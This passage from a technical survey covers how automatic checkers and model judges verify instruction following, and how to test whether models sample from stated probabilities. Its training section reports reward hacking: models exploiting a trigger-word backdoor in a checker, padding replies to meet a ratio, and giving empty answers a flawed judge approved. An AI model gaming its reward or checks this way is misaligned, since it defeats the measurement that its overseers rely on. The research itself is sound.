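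Anand and Chattaraj labelled about 500 replies without seeing the program's verdicts, covering 19 of their 22 checkers. The checker for a short title had treated a line of formatting code at the top of a reply as the title, and it wrongly passed replies because that line was always short enough. After that repair, 18 of the 19 checkers matched the human labels every time. The other, which checked for "at least two named sources", wrongly rejected 3 of 15 replies.

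Perfect agreement on a sample this small is only moderately reassuring. Each checker had between 15 and 31 labels, and a checker that misjudges about 10% of replies would still match all 15 labels about one time in five. An earlier pilot audit led Anand and Chattaraj to adopt more lenient rules, such as ignoring capitals in headings and accepting any kind of list marker, which reversed 8.0% of the verdicts.

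Checkers also change after publication. When Xu and colleagues updated their copy of the IFBench checkers to the latest version, the reference answers to three of their 1,245 tasks no longer passed. The old code may have been too lenient, or the new code may be too strict. Xu and colleagues kept the three tasks and counted them as failures for every model, which lowers each score by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A published score should therefore come with the version of the checker.

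### A language model as judge

A language model can identify a question without a question mark, detect that five copies of "Is that so?" add nothing to a text, and assess tone. These are good reasons to use one as a judge. The main drawback is that its judgments are less reliable than a count.

Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judge the same replies by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply kept a playful tone. Averaged over 14 models, 68.1% of tasks passed when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 61.2% when GPT-5.5 was. Each model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge.

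On individual questions, any two judges agreed 94% to 96% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because about 90% of the answers were "yes" under any judge, and two judges answering at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. Yet all three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically. A model judge therefore seems good enough to compare models over thousands of replies, but its verdict on any single reply is weak evidence.

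Model judges also tend to accept wrong answers, while programs tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checking, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one comparison on a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some programs and models don't follow this pattern, and comparing an answer with a key is a different task from checking a format. Still, the survey gives no reason to expect that replacing a program with a model will remove errors without adding others.

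When checking a ratio, a judge is most useful for labelling sentences and least useful for arithmetic, but its labels need to be very accurate. If a model labels 98% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all nine labels right in only about 83% of nine-sentence replies. One wrong label is enough to fail a reply with an exact 2:1 ratio. If the text is properly punctuated and free of abbreviations, counting question marks will be more accurate and cheaper, and will give the same result every time.

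### Combining programs and models

One compromise is to give each part of the work to whichever tool does it better. Xu and colleagues do this in the half of their benchmark that tests tone, persona and similar instructions. Programs check 2,044 of its 10,003 criteria, including word counts and required phrases, and the judge handles only the rest. NSVIF, a verifier from January 2026 with its own benchmark, VIFBench, combines code, logic and a language model. Logic is useful for checking whether a set of constraints can all be met at once, which neither counting nor reading does well.

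Another option is to have a model review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This suits mathematics, where rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a system of this kind, TinyV, whose small reviewing model improved training results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The same approach would suit a 2:1 checker that mishandles abbreviations, since most of its errors should be false fails. It would not catch false passes, and the reviewing model could add more by accepting answers that the checker was right to reject. Nobody has reported how often TinyV's reviewer does this.

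A language model can also write the checker, as in AutoPyVerifier from April 2026. This is attractive for unusual constraints, because the model writes the program once and the program then gives the same verdict every time. But the program can contain any of the faults in this section, and it will repeat them just as consistently. Gupta and Joshi cite a software-testing audit in which models wrote new tests to catch faulty programs that the old tests had passed. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the known correct solution.

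Models seem to do better at finding faults in a test than at writing one, although the evidence comes from different tasks. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the checker's source code along with each new prompt, and asked it to flag prompts that did not fit the code. It caught 898 of 900 prompts in which they had deliberately planted an error. They had tuned it to flag anything doubtful, even if that meant discarding some good prompts, which is sensible when a model can easily generate replacements.

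### Training on the verdict

Checker errors matter more when the verdict is also a training signal. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a method that trains a model on the results of automatic checks. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes the rewarded replies more probable. In a common version called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on a reply's advantage:

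advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight replies to the request for two statements per question, and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for each passing reply and about −0.58 for each failing one. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An impossible instruction lowers every score on a benchmark, but in training it mostly wastes computing time.

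False passes and false fails reduce what the model can learn. Gupta and Joshi express this with a simple formula for errors that occur at random:

J = 1 − (false pass rate) − (false fail rate)

The false pass rate is the share of bad replies that the checker accepts, and the false fail rate is the share of good replies that it rejects. J is the difference between the average reward of a good reply and that of a bad one. With the error rates from the mathematics comparison, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model checker. As long as J is above zero, the model being trained should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, the checker's verdicts don't help distinguish good replies from bad ones.

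Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because the model can learn the pattern. In experiments reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems to accept any reply containing a certain trigger word. The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often the checker errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

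A pattern of false fails is usually less harmful, since the model can learn to avoid it. If the checker mishandles "approx.", the model might start writing "about", which is no worse for the user. Padding with a stock question is more harmful because it is easy, works for every topic, and always helps to reach the ratio. If a model tries it during training, it will be reinforced, and correcting the counting code won't help.

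Training on format constraints can lower a model's score on general reply quality. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts of constraint checkers, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each reply with one from another system and picks the better, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A strict judge would have lowered the AlpacaEval scores both before and after training, so the replies had probably become worse. This would be expected if the reward covers only the constraint, because the model then loses no reward by neglecting the rest of the request.

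The damage can also extend to unrelated skills. In another experiment from the survey, a small Llama model trained on mathematics with noisy verdicts fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers added the noise on purpose, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much harm a typical constraint checker would do.

One remedy is to reward the quality of the reply as well, but that requires a judge, which a model can also learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of ten training runs in which five collapsed because the judge sometimes approved empty answers and the model learned to give them. Training the judge further on the inputs that fooled it prevented such collapses, although a new search still found inputs that fooled it. For a ratio constraint, rewarding only replies that have both a correct count and the judge's approval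 at least means that the judge can reject padded replies and the counter can reject empty ones.

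## How to measure a rate over many responses

Testing a rate constraint, such as a coin that should land heads 70% of the time, requires sending the same prompt in many independent calls (K) and counting the answers. It is harder to decide how far the measured rate can be from 70% before the model fails the test.

### Collecting the answers

Misaki and Akiba send each prompt 100 times and instruct the model to put its final choice inside tags. Without tags or a similar marker, a program that searches for the first "heads" or "tails" would record the wrong answer when the model discusses heads before choosing tails. They also repeat the whole test ten times, which shows how much the result varies between sets of 100 calls.

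A measured rate applies only to the exact prompt that produced it. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the order of the words changed, the models tended to pick "left" and "right". To estimate the rate more generally, a tester should try several orders and wordings, and report the rate for each before averaging them.

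Swapping the probabilities can also help show why a model always gives the same answer. Suppose the prompt gives A 70% and B 30%, and the model always answers A. If it still answers A after the swap, the numbers probably don't affect its answer. If it switches to B, the numbers do affect its answer, but it always picks the likelier option. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran this check on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* and found that the model switched its answer.

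Some replies will contain no valid answer, perhaps because the model refuses or names something that isn't an option. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) treat invalid replies during training as an extra outcome with a target probability of zero. During evaluation, they leave these replies out when calculating each answer's share and report how common they were.

Whether unreadable replies are counted can change the verdict. Suppose the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and 200 calls produce 126 heads, 54 tails and 20 unreadable replies. Leaving out the 20 gives exactly 70% heads. Counting them as a third outcome gives shares of 63%, 27% and 10%, a total variation distance of 0.10 from the target. Leaving them out suits software that retries after an unreadable reply, but they should be counted if the software gets only one attempt.

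Leaving out the 20 responses that gave neither heads nor tails can hide a bias, for example if the model refuses more often when it would otherwise have said tails. A cautious tester can count all 20 as tails and then all 20 as heads, which puts the share of heads between 63% and 73%.

Small models can fail to give a valid answer in most of their replies. In one test from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, only about 14% of 5,000 replies from Qwen3-0.6B contained a valid answer. The study's analysis of preferences excludes any condition where valid answers have a probability below 10%, because the shares among valid answers would describe only a small part of what the model does. That threshold is sensible for studying preferences, but a compliance test should set a much higher one, because at 10% nine users in ten get no usable answer.

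### Choosing a distance

Once the counts are in, the tester needs a number for the gap between the empirical distribution P and the target distribution Q. Total variation distance (TV) is the usual choice for options without a natural order, such as heads and tails or the letters A to D:

TV = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The sum runs over the options. TV is the smallest fraction of replies that would have to change for the shares to match the target. If a model gives heads 60% of the time instead of the target of 70%, changing one reply in ten would fix it, so TV is 0.10.

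Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Khalifa and colleagues used in training, measures how much evidence against the target an average reply provides:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

KL divergence fits naturally with likelihoods and training objectives, but it is awkward to report because it can be infinite. KL(P‖Q), where P is the observed distribution and Q is the target, is infinite if the model gives even one answer whose target probability is zero, such as an unreadable reply counted as an extra outcome. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if the model never gives an option that it should sometimes give.

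Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is always finite and treats the two distributions alike, so it suits comparisons across many models, some of which may never use one of the options. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some software returns the square root instead. A JS figure therefore means little unless the tester gives the logarithm base and says whether the square root was taken.

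None of these three measures takes account of how far apart two answers are. Suppose a model should answer 1 half the time and 10 half the time. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 9 has a TV of 0.5, and so does one that splits them between 1 and 2. Wasserstein distance separates them, because it measures how much probability has to move and how far:

W = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

F is the cumulative distribution, the share of answers at or below x. The model that outputs 9 instead of 10 has a distance of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the one that outputs 2 has a distance of 0.5 × 8 = 4. Zhao and colleagues use this distance because their targets are distributions over numbers. The distance depends on the unit, so a result in centimetres is 100 times the same result in metres.

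Now take the 70/30 coin and a model that always answers heads, so P is (1, 0) and Q is (0.7, 0.3). TV is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30, and KL is ln(1/0.7) = 0.357. For JS, the average M is (0.85, 0.15), which gives

JS = ½ ln(1/0.85) + ½ [0.7 ln(0.7/0.85) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15)] = 0.117

These are the scores of a model with no randomness. The table compares them with the averages Misaki and Akiba got from ten sets of 100 draws by an ordinary random number generator. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the Wasserstein distance equals TV.

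| Distance | Always the likelier answer | Random number generator, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| KL | 0.357 | 0.0076 |
| JS, natural logarithms | 0.117 | 0.0019 |

The constant-answer score is the TV of a model that always gives the same answer, and it equals 1 minus that answer's target probability. If the model always gives the more likely answer, the score is 0.50 for a fair coin, 0.10 for a 90/10 target and 0.01 for a 99/1 target. A TV of 0.10 is therefore fairly good for a fair coin, but at 90/10 it is no better than always giving the more likely answer. Papers should report the constant-answer score next to every distance.

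### What a perfect sampler would score

Even a perfect sampler usually scores above zero, because its share of heads varies by chance. With 200 calls and a target of 70%, that share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so it falls between about 64% and 76% in 95% of tests. The sampler's average total variation distance (TV) from the target is about 0.026. That average is the noise floor, so a model that scores 0.03 on this test has shown no detectable error.

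As long as every option should come up at least a few times, the average floor is close to

0.4 × Σ √(Qᵢ(1 − Qᵢ) / K)

Halving the floor takes four times as many calls. The floor also rises with the number of options. If the task is to pick uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100, 200 calls give an average of only two answers per number, and a perfect sampler would have a TV of about 0.27. That is almost as high as the TV of a constant answer on the 70/30 coin.

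Raw distances for different targets are therefore not comparable. Arabi and colleagues correct for this with excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulation. An excess of 0 means the model did as well as a perfect sampler does on average.

Excess TV is much fairer than raw TV, but it understates the error of models with a clear bias. Suppose a model's true rate is 60% and the target is 70%. Over 200 calls, chance raises the measured share about as often as it lowers it, and almost never raises it as far as 70%, so the measured TV averages 0.10, which is the true gap. Subtracting the floor of 0.026 leaves 0.074, which is too low. It seems best to report the measured TV and the floor side by side.

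Jang and colleagues use a simpler rule and count any TV above 0.20 as a failure. This works for their tasks because a perfect sampler averages below 0.06 with at most five options and 200 calls. A constant answer scores at least 0.30 because no option has a target above 70%. The same cut-off would work poorly elsewhere, since a perfect sampler of numbers from 1 to 100 would fail and a model that always gives the more likely answer would pass when the target is 85/15.

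### Tests that look for a deviation

A significance test turns the comparison with a perfect sampler into a probability. For separate options, the standard one is the chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If 200 flips give 120 heads and 80 tails when the target implies 140 and 60, χ² is 400/140 + 400/60 = 9.5. A perfect sampler would get a value at least that large only about 0.2% of the time, so the tester rejects the idea that the true rate is 70%. The calculation becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five per option. For a uniform choice among the numbers from 1 to 100, that means at least 500 calls.

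For continuous values, such as heights, testers usually use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's answers and of the target. Zhao and colleagues compare the model's 1,000 answers with 1,000 reference values drawn from the target. At the 1% level, this test rejects the hypothesis that the two samples share a distribution if the gap exceeds about 0.073. Comparing the answers with the target's exact cumulative distribution would have lowered the threshold to about 0.051, because the reference values add noise.

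When either test doesn't reject the target, that means only that the data haven't ruled it out, as Gu and colleagues correctly explain, though researchers often say the model "passed". With few calls, the data can't rule out much. At the 1% level, the chi-square test passes any observed share within about 12 points of 70% when there are 100 calls, within 3.7 points when there are 1,000, and within 0.4 points when there are 100,000. A model with a true rate of 69% would pass about 99% of the tests with 100 calls and fail practically every test with 100,000. Testers can therefore make a model that misses the target more likely to pass by collecting less data.

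The significance level can mislead in the same way. A "stricter" level, such as 0.5% instead of 5%, requires stronger evidence to fail the model, so the test is easier to pass. When Zhao and colleagues varied the level, Kimi-K2's pass rate across 15 distributions in batch generation rose from 13% at the 5% level to 33% at the 0.5% level. The number of tests also matters, because a perfect sampler tested on 15 distributions at the 1% level would fail at least one of them about 14% of the time.

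Any fixed deviation produces smaller and smaller p-values as calls accumulate, so falling p-values don't show that a model is getting worse. Only a growing distance would show that something had changed. Zhao and colleagues report that the Wasserstein distance rose gradually as they went from 50 to 2,000 calls, even for independent calls. In a batch, the long context could be causing a real increase. But independent calls all start from the same prompt, so making more of them can't by itself change the answers, and chance or a change in the service is a more likely explanation.

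### Tests that look for compliance

An equivalence test assumes at the start that the model's rate misses the target by at least a stated tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. For a single rate, the tester can calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the tolerated range. A model whose true rate is at the edge of that range will wrongly pass at most about 5% of the time.

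The table applies both kinds of test to a 70% target, with a tolerance of 5 points for the equivalence test.

| Calls | Share of heads | 90% interval | Chi-square test, 1% level | Equivalence test, 65% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 54.0% to 70.0% | not rejected | not shown |
| 200 | 70% | 64.7% to 75.3% | not rejected | not shown |
| 1,000 | 69% | 66.6% to 71.4% | not rejected | compliant |
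| 100,000 | 69% | 68.8% to 69.2% | rejected | compliant |

Even if a model hits a 70% target exactly in 200 calls, that doesn't show that its true rate is within 5 points of the target. With 100,000 calls, the chi-square test rejects a model that is one point off, a difference hardly any user would notice, while the equivalence test passes it.

The tolerance must depend on how the responses will be used. For a quiz whose correct answers should be spread over four positions, a few percentage points either way will do little harm. A game-playing program whose opponent looks for patterns may need a much narrower range. The tester should set the tolerance before seeing the data, as with a ratio inside one response.

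With more than two options, the tester can set a tolerance on the distance instead. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) develops such a test for a class of distances that includes twice the TV. The absolute values in TV create a sharp corner where a share equals its target, so earlier tests used smoother distances. The new test uses the bootstrap, which simulates many fresh samples to see how the measured distance varies by chance.

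All of this takes more samples when there are many options. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) lists the known sample requirements. Let N be the number of options and ε the smallest total variation distance (TV) worth detecting. The number of independent samples needed to tell an exact match from a distribution at least ε away grows like √N/ε². Estimating how far a distribution is from uniform takes far more samples, and that number grows almost in proportion to N.

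The square root arises because the test depends on repeated answers. A model that uses only 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100 has a TV distance of 0.5 from uniform. If the tester doesn't know which 50, the model's first few answers look just like a perfect sampler's, because neither has repeated a number yet. Repeats become likely after roughly √N calls, and the narrower range starts to show only then.

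An equivalence test is closer to the task that needs more samples, because it has to accept distributions that are slightly off. Theorists call this tolerant testing. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) states the tolerance as a sum of absolute differences, without the factor of one half used in total variation distance (TV), so its tolerance of 0.10 is a TV of 0.05.

### How many calls to make

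Testing a two-way choice takes a manageable number of calls. The middle column below gives the number needed to detect a deviation from 70% four times in five (80% power) at the 5% significance level. The last column gives the number a perfect sampler needs to pass an equivalence test four times in five.

| Gap or tolerance | Calls to detect a true rate this far below 70% | Calls to show compliance within this tolerance |
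|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 170 | 180 |
| 5 points | 675 | 720 |
| 1 point | 16,600 | 18,000 |

Telling whether a model's true rate is 65% or 70% takes about 675 calls, or about 1,000 at the 1% significance level. With 200 calls, a test would detect that a 65% model falls short of 70% about one time in three. Comparing two models with each other is harder because both measured rates are noisy. If one model's true rate is 65% and the other's is 70%, detecting the difference takes about 1,380 calls per model.

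The tester should also choose K in advance. Someone who checks the result after every 50 calls and stops at the first significant deviation will wrongly reject far more than 5% of perfect samplers.

Testing for a rare event takes many calls. If a model should mention a sponsor in 1% of its replies, a perfectly compliant model will still produce no mentions in 100 calls 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). After 300 calls without a mention, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no events occur, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of calls, so zero events in 3,000 calls put the rate below about 0.1%.

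Distance measures are nearly useless when the target rate is very low. If a model should mention a sponsor in 1% of responses but never does, its total variation distance from the target is 0.01. A perfect sampler averages about 0.005 over 200 calls, and both numbers look excellent. It is better to report the number of mentions with a confidence interval, which shows that zero mentions in 200 calls is compatible with a true rate of either 1% or zero.

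### A correct share can still have a pattern

If a model alternates between heads and tails for 200 flips, its total variation distance from a fair coin is zero and the chi-square test detects no deviation, because both use only the totals.

One way to test the order is autocorrelation. The tester writes heads as 1 and tails as 0 and calculates the correlation between each answer and the next:

ρ₁ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

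Here x̄ is the average answer. Independent flips give a ρ₁ near 0, strict alternation gives almost −1, and long runs of the same answer give a value close to 1. For n independent answers, ρ₁ lies within ±1.96/√n about 95% of the time, which is ±0.14 for 200 flips.

Comparing each answer only with its neighbour can miss longer cycles. Gu and colleagues found a batch of digits in which the values repeated every ten places. A cycle like this can have a low correlation between neighbours but a high one between digits ten places apart. The tester should therefore check many distances, called lags, although the correlation at about one lag in 20 will fall outside the 95% band by chance.

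If the options have no numerical order, as with colours, the tester can instead count transitions, or how often each answer follows every possible answer, including itself. A perfect sampler is as likely to pick blue after red as after green. With ten options there are 100 possible transitions, so 1,000 answers supply only about ten of each. For a coin, it is simpler to count runs, which are unbroken stretches of one answer. 200 fair flips should contain about 100 runs, usually between 87 and 114, whereas strict alternation produces 200. *FLIPS* (2026) applies the runs test and similar ones to bit sequences written by language models and uses the results to tell models apart.

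Dependence also undermines the other tests, since the chi-square and KS tests assume independent answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measures the damage with an effective sample size:

effective n = n × (1 − ρ₁) / (1 + ρ₁)

With an autocorrelation of 0.3, 200 answers carry about as much information about the rate as 108 independent ones. A negative autocorrelation keeps the share closer to its long-run value than independent answers would, so an unusually close match is a warning sign that the answers may not be independent. In one batch from GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance of 0.00004 from a 70% target. A perfect sampler making 1,000 draws would come that close at most about 3% of the time. The match may have been luck, or the model may have been balancing its list as it wrote.

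*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) provides direct evidence of such balancing. A DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should shuffle its list of samples but couldn't, so it would list each item as many times as the target required. The study tested for this kind of order with the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 for independent values and approaches 4 for alternating ones. It also measured how unpredictable each answer was given the one before.

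When responses come from separate calls, their order should show no pattern. If it does, something outside the prompt is probably connecting the calls, such as a cache that returns stored replies. When Gu and colleagues let models run code, supposedly independent calls kept returning the same values, seemingly because the software started its random number generator from the same state each time. Repeating the whole test, as Misaki and Akiba do, is a useful check. At a 70% target, the shares from ten sets of 100 calls should have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If all ten shares are exactly 70%, the answers aren't independent draws.

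Passing these tests doesn't prove that the answers are unpredictable. A pseudorandom number generator passes them all, yet anyone who knows its starting value can predict every draw. That doesn't matter for synthetic survey answers, but in a game, an opponent who has found the value could use it to win.

### When token probabilities can replace repeated calls

With some models, the tester can see the probability of each possible next token. If the answer is a single token, one call shows the whole distribution, so there is no noise floor and sample size doesn't matter. Arabi and colleagues calculated exact distributions this way for 27 of their targets, all with 12 outcomes or fewer. The untrained model's median TV was 0.37, which can't be due to sampling error.

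Jang and colleagues used both methods, reading the 20 most probable tokens and making 200 calls. They measured the gap between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, but the smallest gap they found across their targets was 3.75, or odds of about 42 to 1. At temperature 1, a model with that gap will answer heads about 98% of the time, so the tester should expect nearly all 200 replies to be the same.

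"Heads", "heads" and "The coin landed on heads" are the same answer, so the tester has to add up the probabilities of every form that the parser would accept. If a form spans several tokens, the tester has to multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens.

Sampling settings can also change the measured rate. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%, and discards the rest. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.97 and tails 0.03, top-p sampling at 95% will never produce tails, even though the raw probabilities match a 97/3 target.

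Sampling a few thousand real replies is a good way to check the whole calculation. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares the two methods on the numbers from 1 to 30. The calculated TV from uniform was 0.708, and the TV from 5,000 sampled replies was 0.728. The paper attributes the gap to the upward bias of distances measured on finite samples. Ordinary noise could also explain much of it, since only about 720 of those replies contained a valid number.

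Measuring the rate from the first token fails for models that reason before they answer, because the model may already have chosen its answer while reasoning. Gu and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off, but users may never see the model in that mode. Measuring the rate with reasoning on requires letting the model finish many separate replies and counting the answers.

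## How closely models hit stated probabilities

Most models miss a stated probability by a wide margin when each answer comes from a separate call. When asked to flip a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, they typically answer heads on nearly every call. They come closer to the stated probability when they write many flips in one response. Models change quickly, so results may depend on which ones a study tested. The newest results cover models from autumn 2026.

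### Early tests with coins and dice

Researchers have asked language models for random numbers and dice rolls since at least 2023. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one of the first studies, GPT-4's dice rolls looked uniform, but only because each roll depended on the ones before. A 2025 study had 20 models play rock-paper-scissors, and they strayed from an even mix of moves regardless of size or temperature. Another ran a standard set of randomness tests. The best model passed fewer than a third of them, while Python's random number generators passed more than 87%.

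Some early models showed extreme biases. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, gave "5" a probability of over 60%. Asked for a name, Mistral-7B-Instruct chose "Avery" 40 times more often than expected from US figures.

In *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Gu and colleagues cited earlier) tested a wider range of distributions. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Vicuna everyday problems, such as predicting exam scores from last semester's average, and asked for 100 values in one response. The models did best on the bell curve, where Vicuna passed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 1% level in 50% of its runs and GPT-4 in 40%. No model ever passed on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as calls per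 hour.

With 100 values, a model fails this test only if its cumulative shares are off by at least 16 percentage points at some value. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the distribution, while a failure is stronger evidence that it didn't.

The design also couldn't show whether a model can make a single random draw. That requires independent calls, and here every value after the first had earlier ones in its context. Gu, Pang and colleagues also tried asking for one value at a time, but they used only GPT-3.5 and kept all 100 requests in the same conversation. The results were mostly similar or worse.

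### Batches and independent calls compared

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a test of both methods on 11 models and 15 distributions. They drew 1,000 values with each method at a temperature of 1. A model passed if its values didn't differ significantly from the stated distribution at the 1% level.

In batches, the median model passed one distribution in 15 (7%). In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none. The table also gives the Wasserstein distance for the 70% coin, which the researchers presented as a number that should be 1 in 70% of draws and 0 otherwise.

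| Model | Passed in a batch (of 15) | Passed in independent calls (of 15) | Coin distance, batch | Coin distance, independent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.31 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
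| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A model that always answers 1 should be 0.30 from a 70% target, but five models scored 0.32. This is probably because the researchers measured the distance from 1,000 random draws, which seem to have contained about 68% ones. If so, those five models answered 1 on practically every call, and GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2 did so at least 94% of the time. The random draws used to score GPT-4o would then also have contained about 68% ones, which is unremarkable for 1,000 draws with a 70% chance of a 1.

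Llama 4 Scout's pass on the coin was the only pass in 165 tests with independent calls. It may not mean much, since the study tested only a 70% coin and had no swapped version to show whether the number in the prompt had any effect.

Newer models weren't clearly better. GPT-4o, from 2024, had the best result in batches, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the distributions into three tiers and report that accuracy falls steadily as complexity rises. In batches, the models passed 11 of 33 tests on the simplest tier (the coin, the bell curve and an even spread from 0 to 1), 1 of 44 on the middle tier and 6 of 88 on the hardest. Familiar distributions are clearly easier, but the pass rate doesn't fall again from the middle tier to the hardest. The average Wasserstein distance does grow from tier to tier, but this is partly because several of the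 hardest distributions have much wider spreads, which makes the distance larger for an equally poor imitation.

### Correction and drift in long lists

Suppose a model has written 50 flips of the 70% coin and 45 of them are heads. A perfect sampler would still give heads with probability 0.7 on the next flip, but the excess of heads can make a language model more likely to write tails. If the model then writes 25 heads in the next 50 flips, the list ends at exactly 70%. The model can't correct the rate this way when each flip comes from an independent call, because it can't see the earlier flips.

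When Gu and colleagues repeated their batches many times, whole batches sometimes matched an even distribution fairly well, but the first values across batches did not, and neither did the second values. For the bell curve, the first value in every batch fell within a very narrow range. The model has no earlier values to balance when it produces the first one, so that value is as biased as the answer to a single call.

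Correction works less well as the list grows. Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 values from the coin and the bell curve. The distance from the target improved at first, then rose steadily in lists of more than 1,000. The researchers split this change into two parts:

error at length N = error at the shortest length − correction + drift

Correction is the drop from the error on the shortest list to the lowest error so far, and drift is the rise since that lowest error. For example, if the error is 0.10 at 50 values, 0.04 at 300 and 0.09 at 2,000, then at 2,000 values the correction is 0.06 and the drift is 0.05. The error at any length equals the error on the shortest list, minus the correction, plus the drift. This equation is true of any series of errors by definition, so it measures the drift but doesn't explain it.

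Zhao and colleagues favour exposure bias as the explanation. A model learns from text that people wrote, but in a long list it has to continue from its own output, so early mistakes become part of the context and lead to more. Poor counting is another plausible cause, since a model needs some kind of tally to correct a share. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values in one response, models often returned the wrong number. The 2024 study had the same problem with lists of 100. A model that loses track of a list's length probably also loses track of the share of heads.

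### Exam answers and image prompts

Zhao and colleagues also tried two practical tasks with six of their models, using 1,000 independent calls for each. One was to write a four-option medical exam question. They stated in the prompt that correct answers should be evenly distributed among A, B, C and D.

All six models distributed the correct answers to their medical questions very unevenly across the answer positions. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, so someone who knew no medicine could score 54.6% by always picking C. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% of its questions and at D in 5.5%.

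The prompt may have made this task harder than necessary by asking for a single question. One question can't have evenly distributed answers, so the model has to infer that the request covers many calls it can't see. Guo and colleagues repeated the task with a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which put 63.9% of correct answers at C and 3.3% at A. Gemini models also put the correct answer at C most often when Gu and colleagues asked for a multiple-choice question without mentioning position. Favoring C therefore seems to be a default that the instruction does little to change.

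The other task was to write a prompt for an image generator describing a person wearing a coat. The instructions gave exact percentages for gender and ethnicity, an average height of 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven equally likely coat colours.

| Model | Men | Hispanic people | Most common coat colour | Standard deviation of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target* | 49.5% | 20.0% | 14.3% each | 10 cm |
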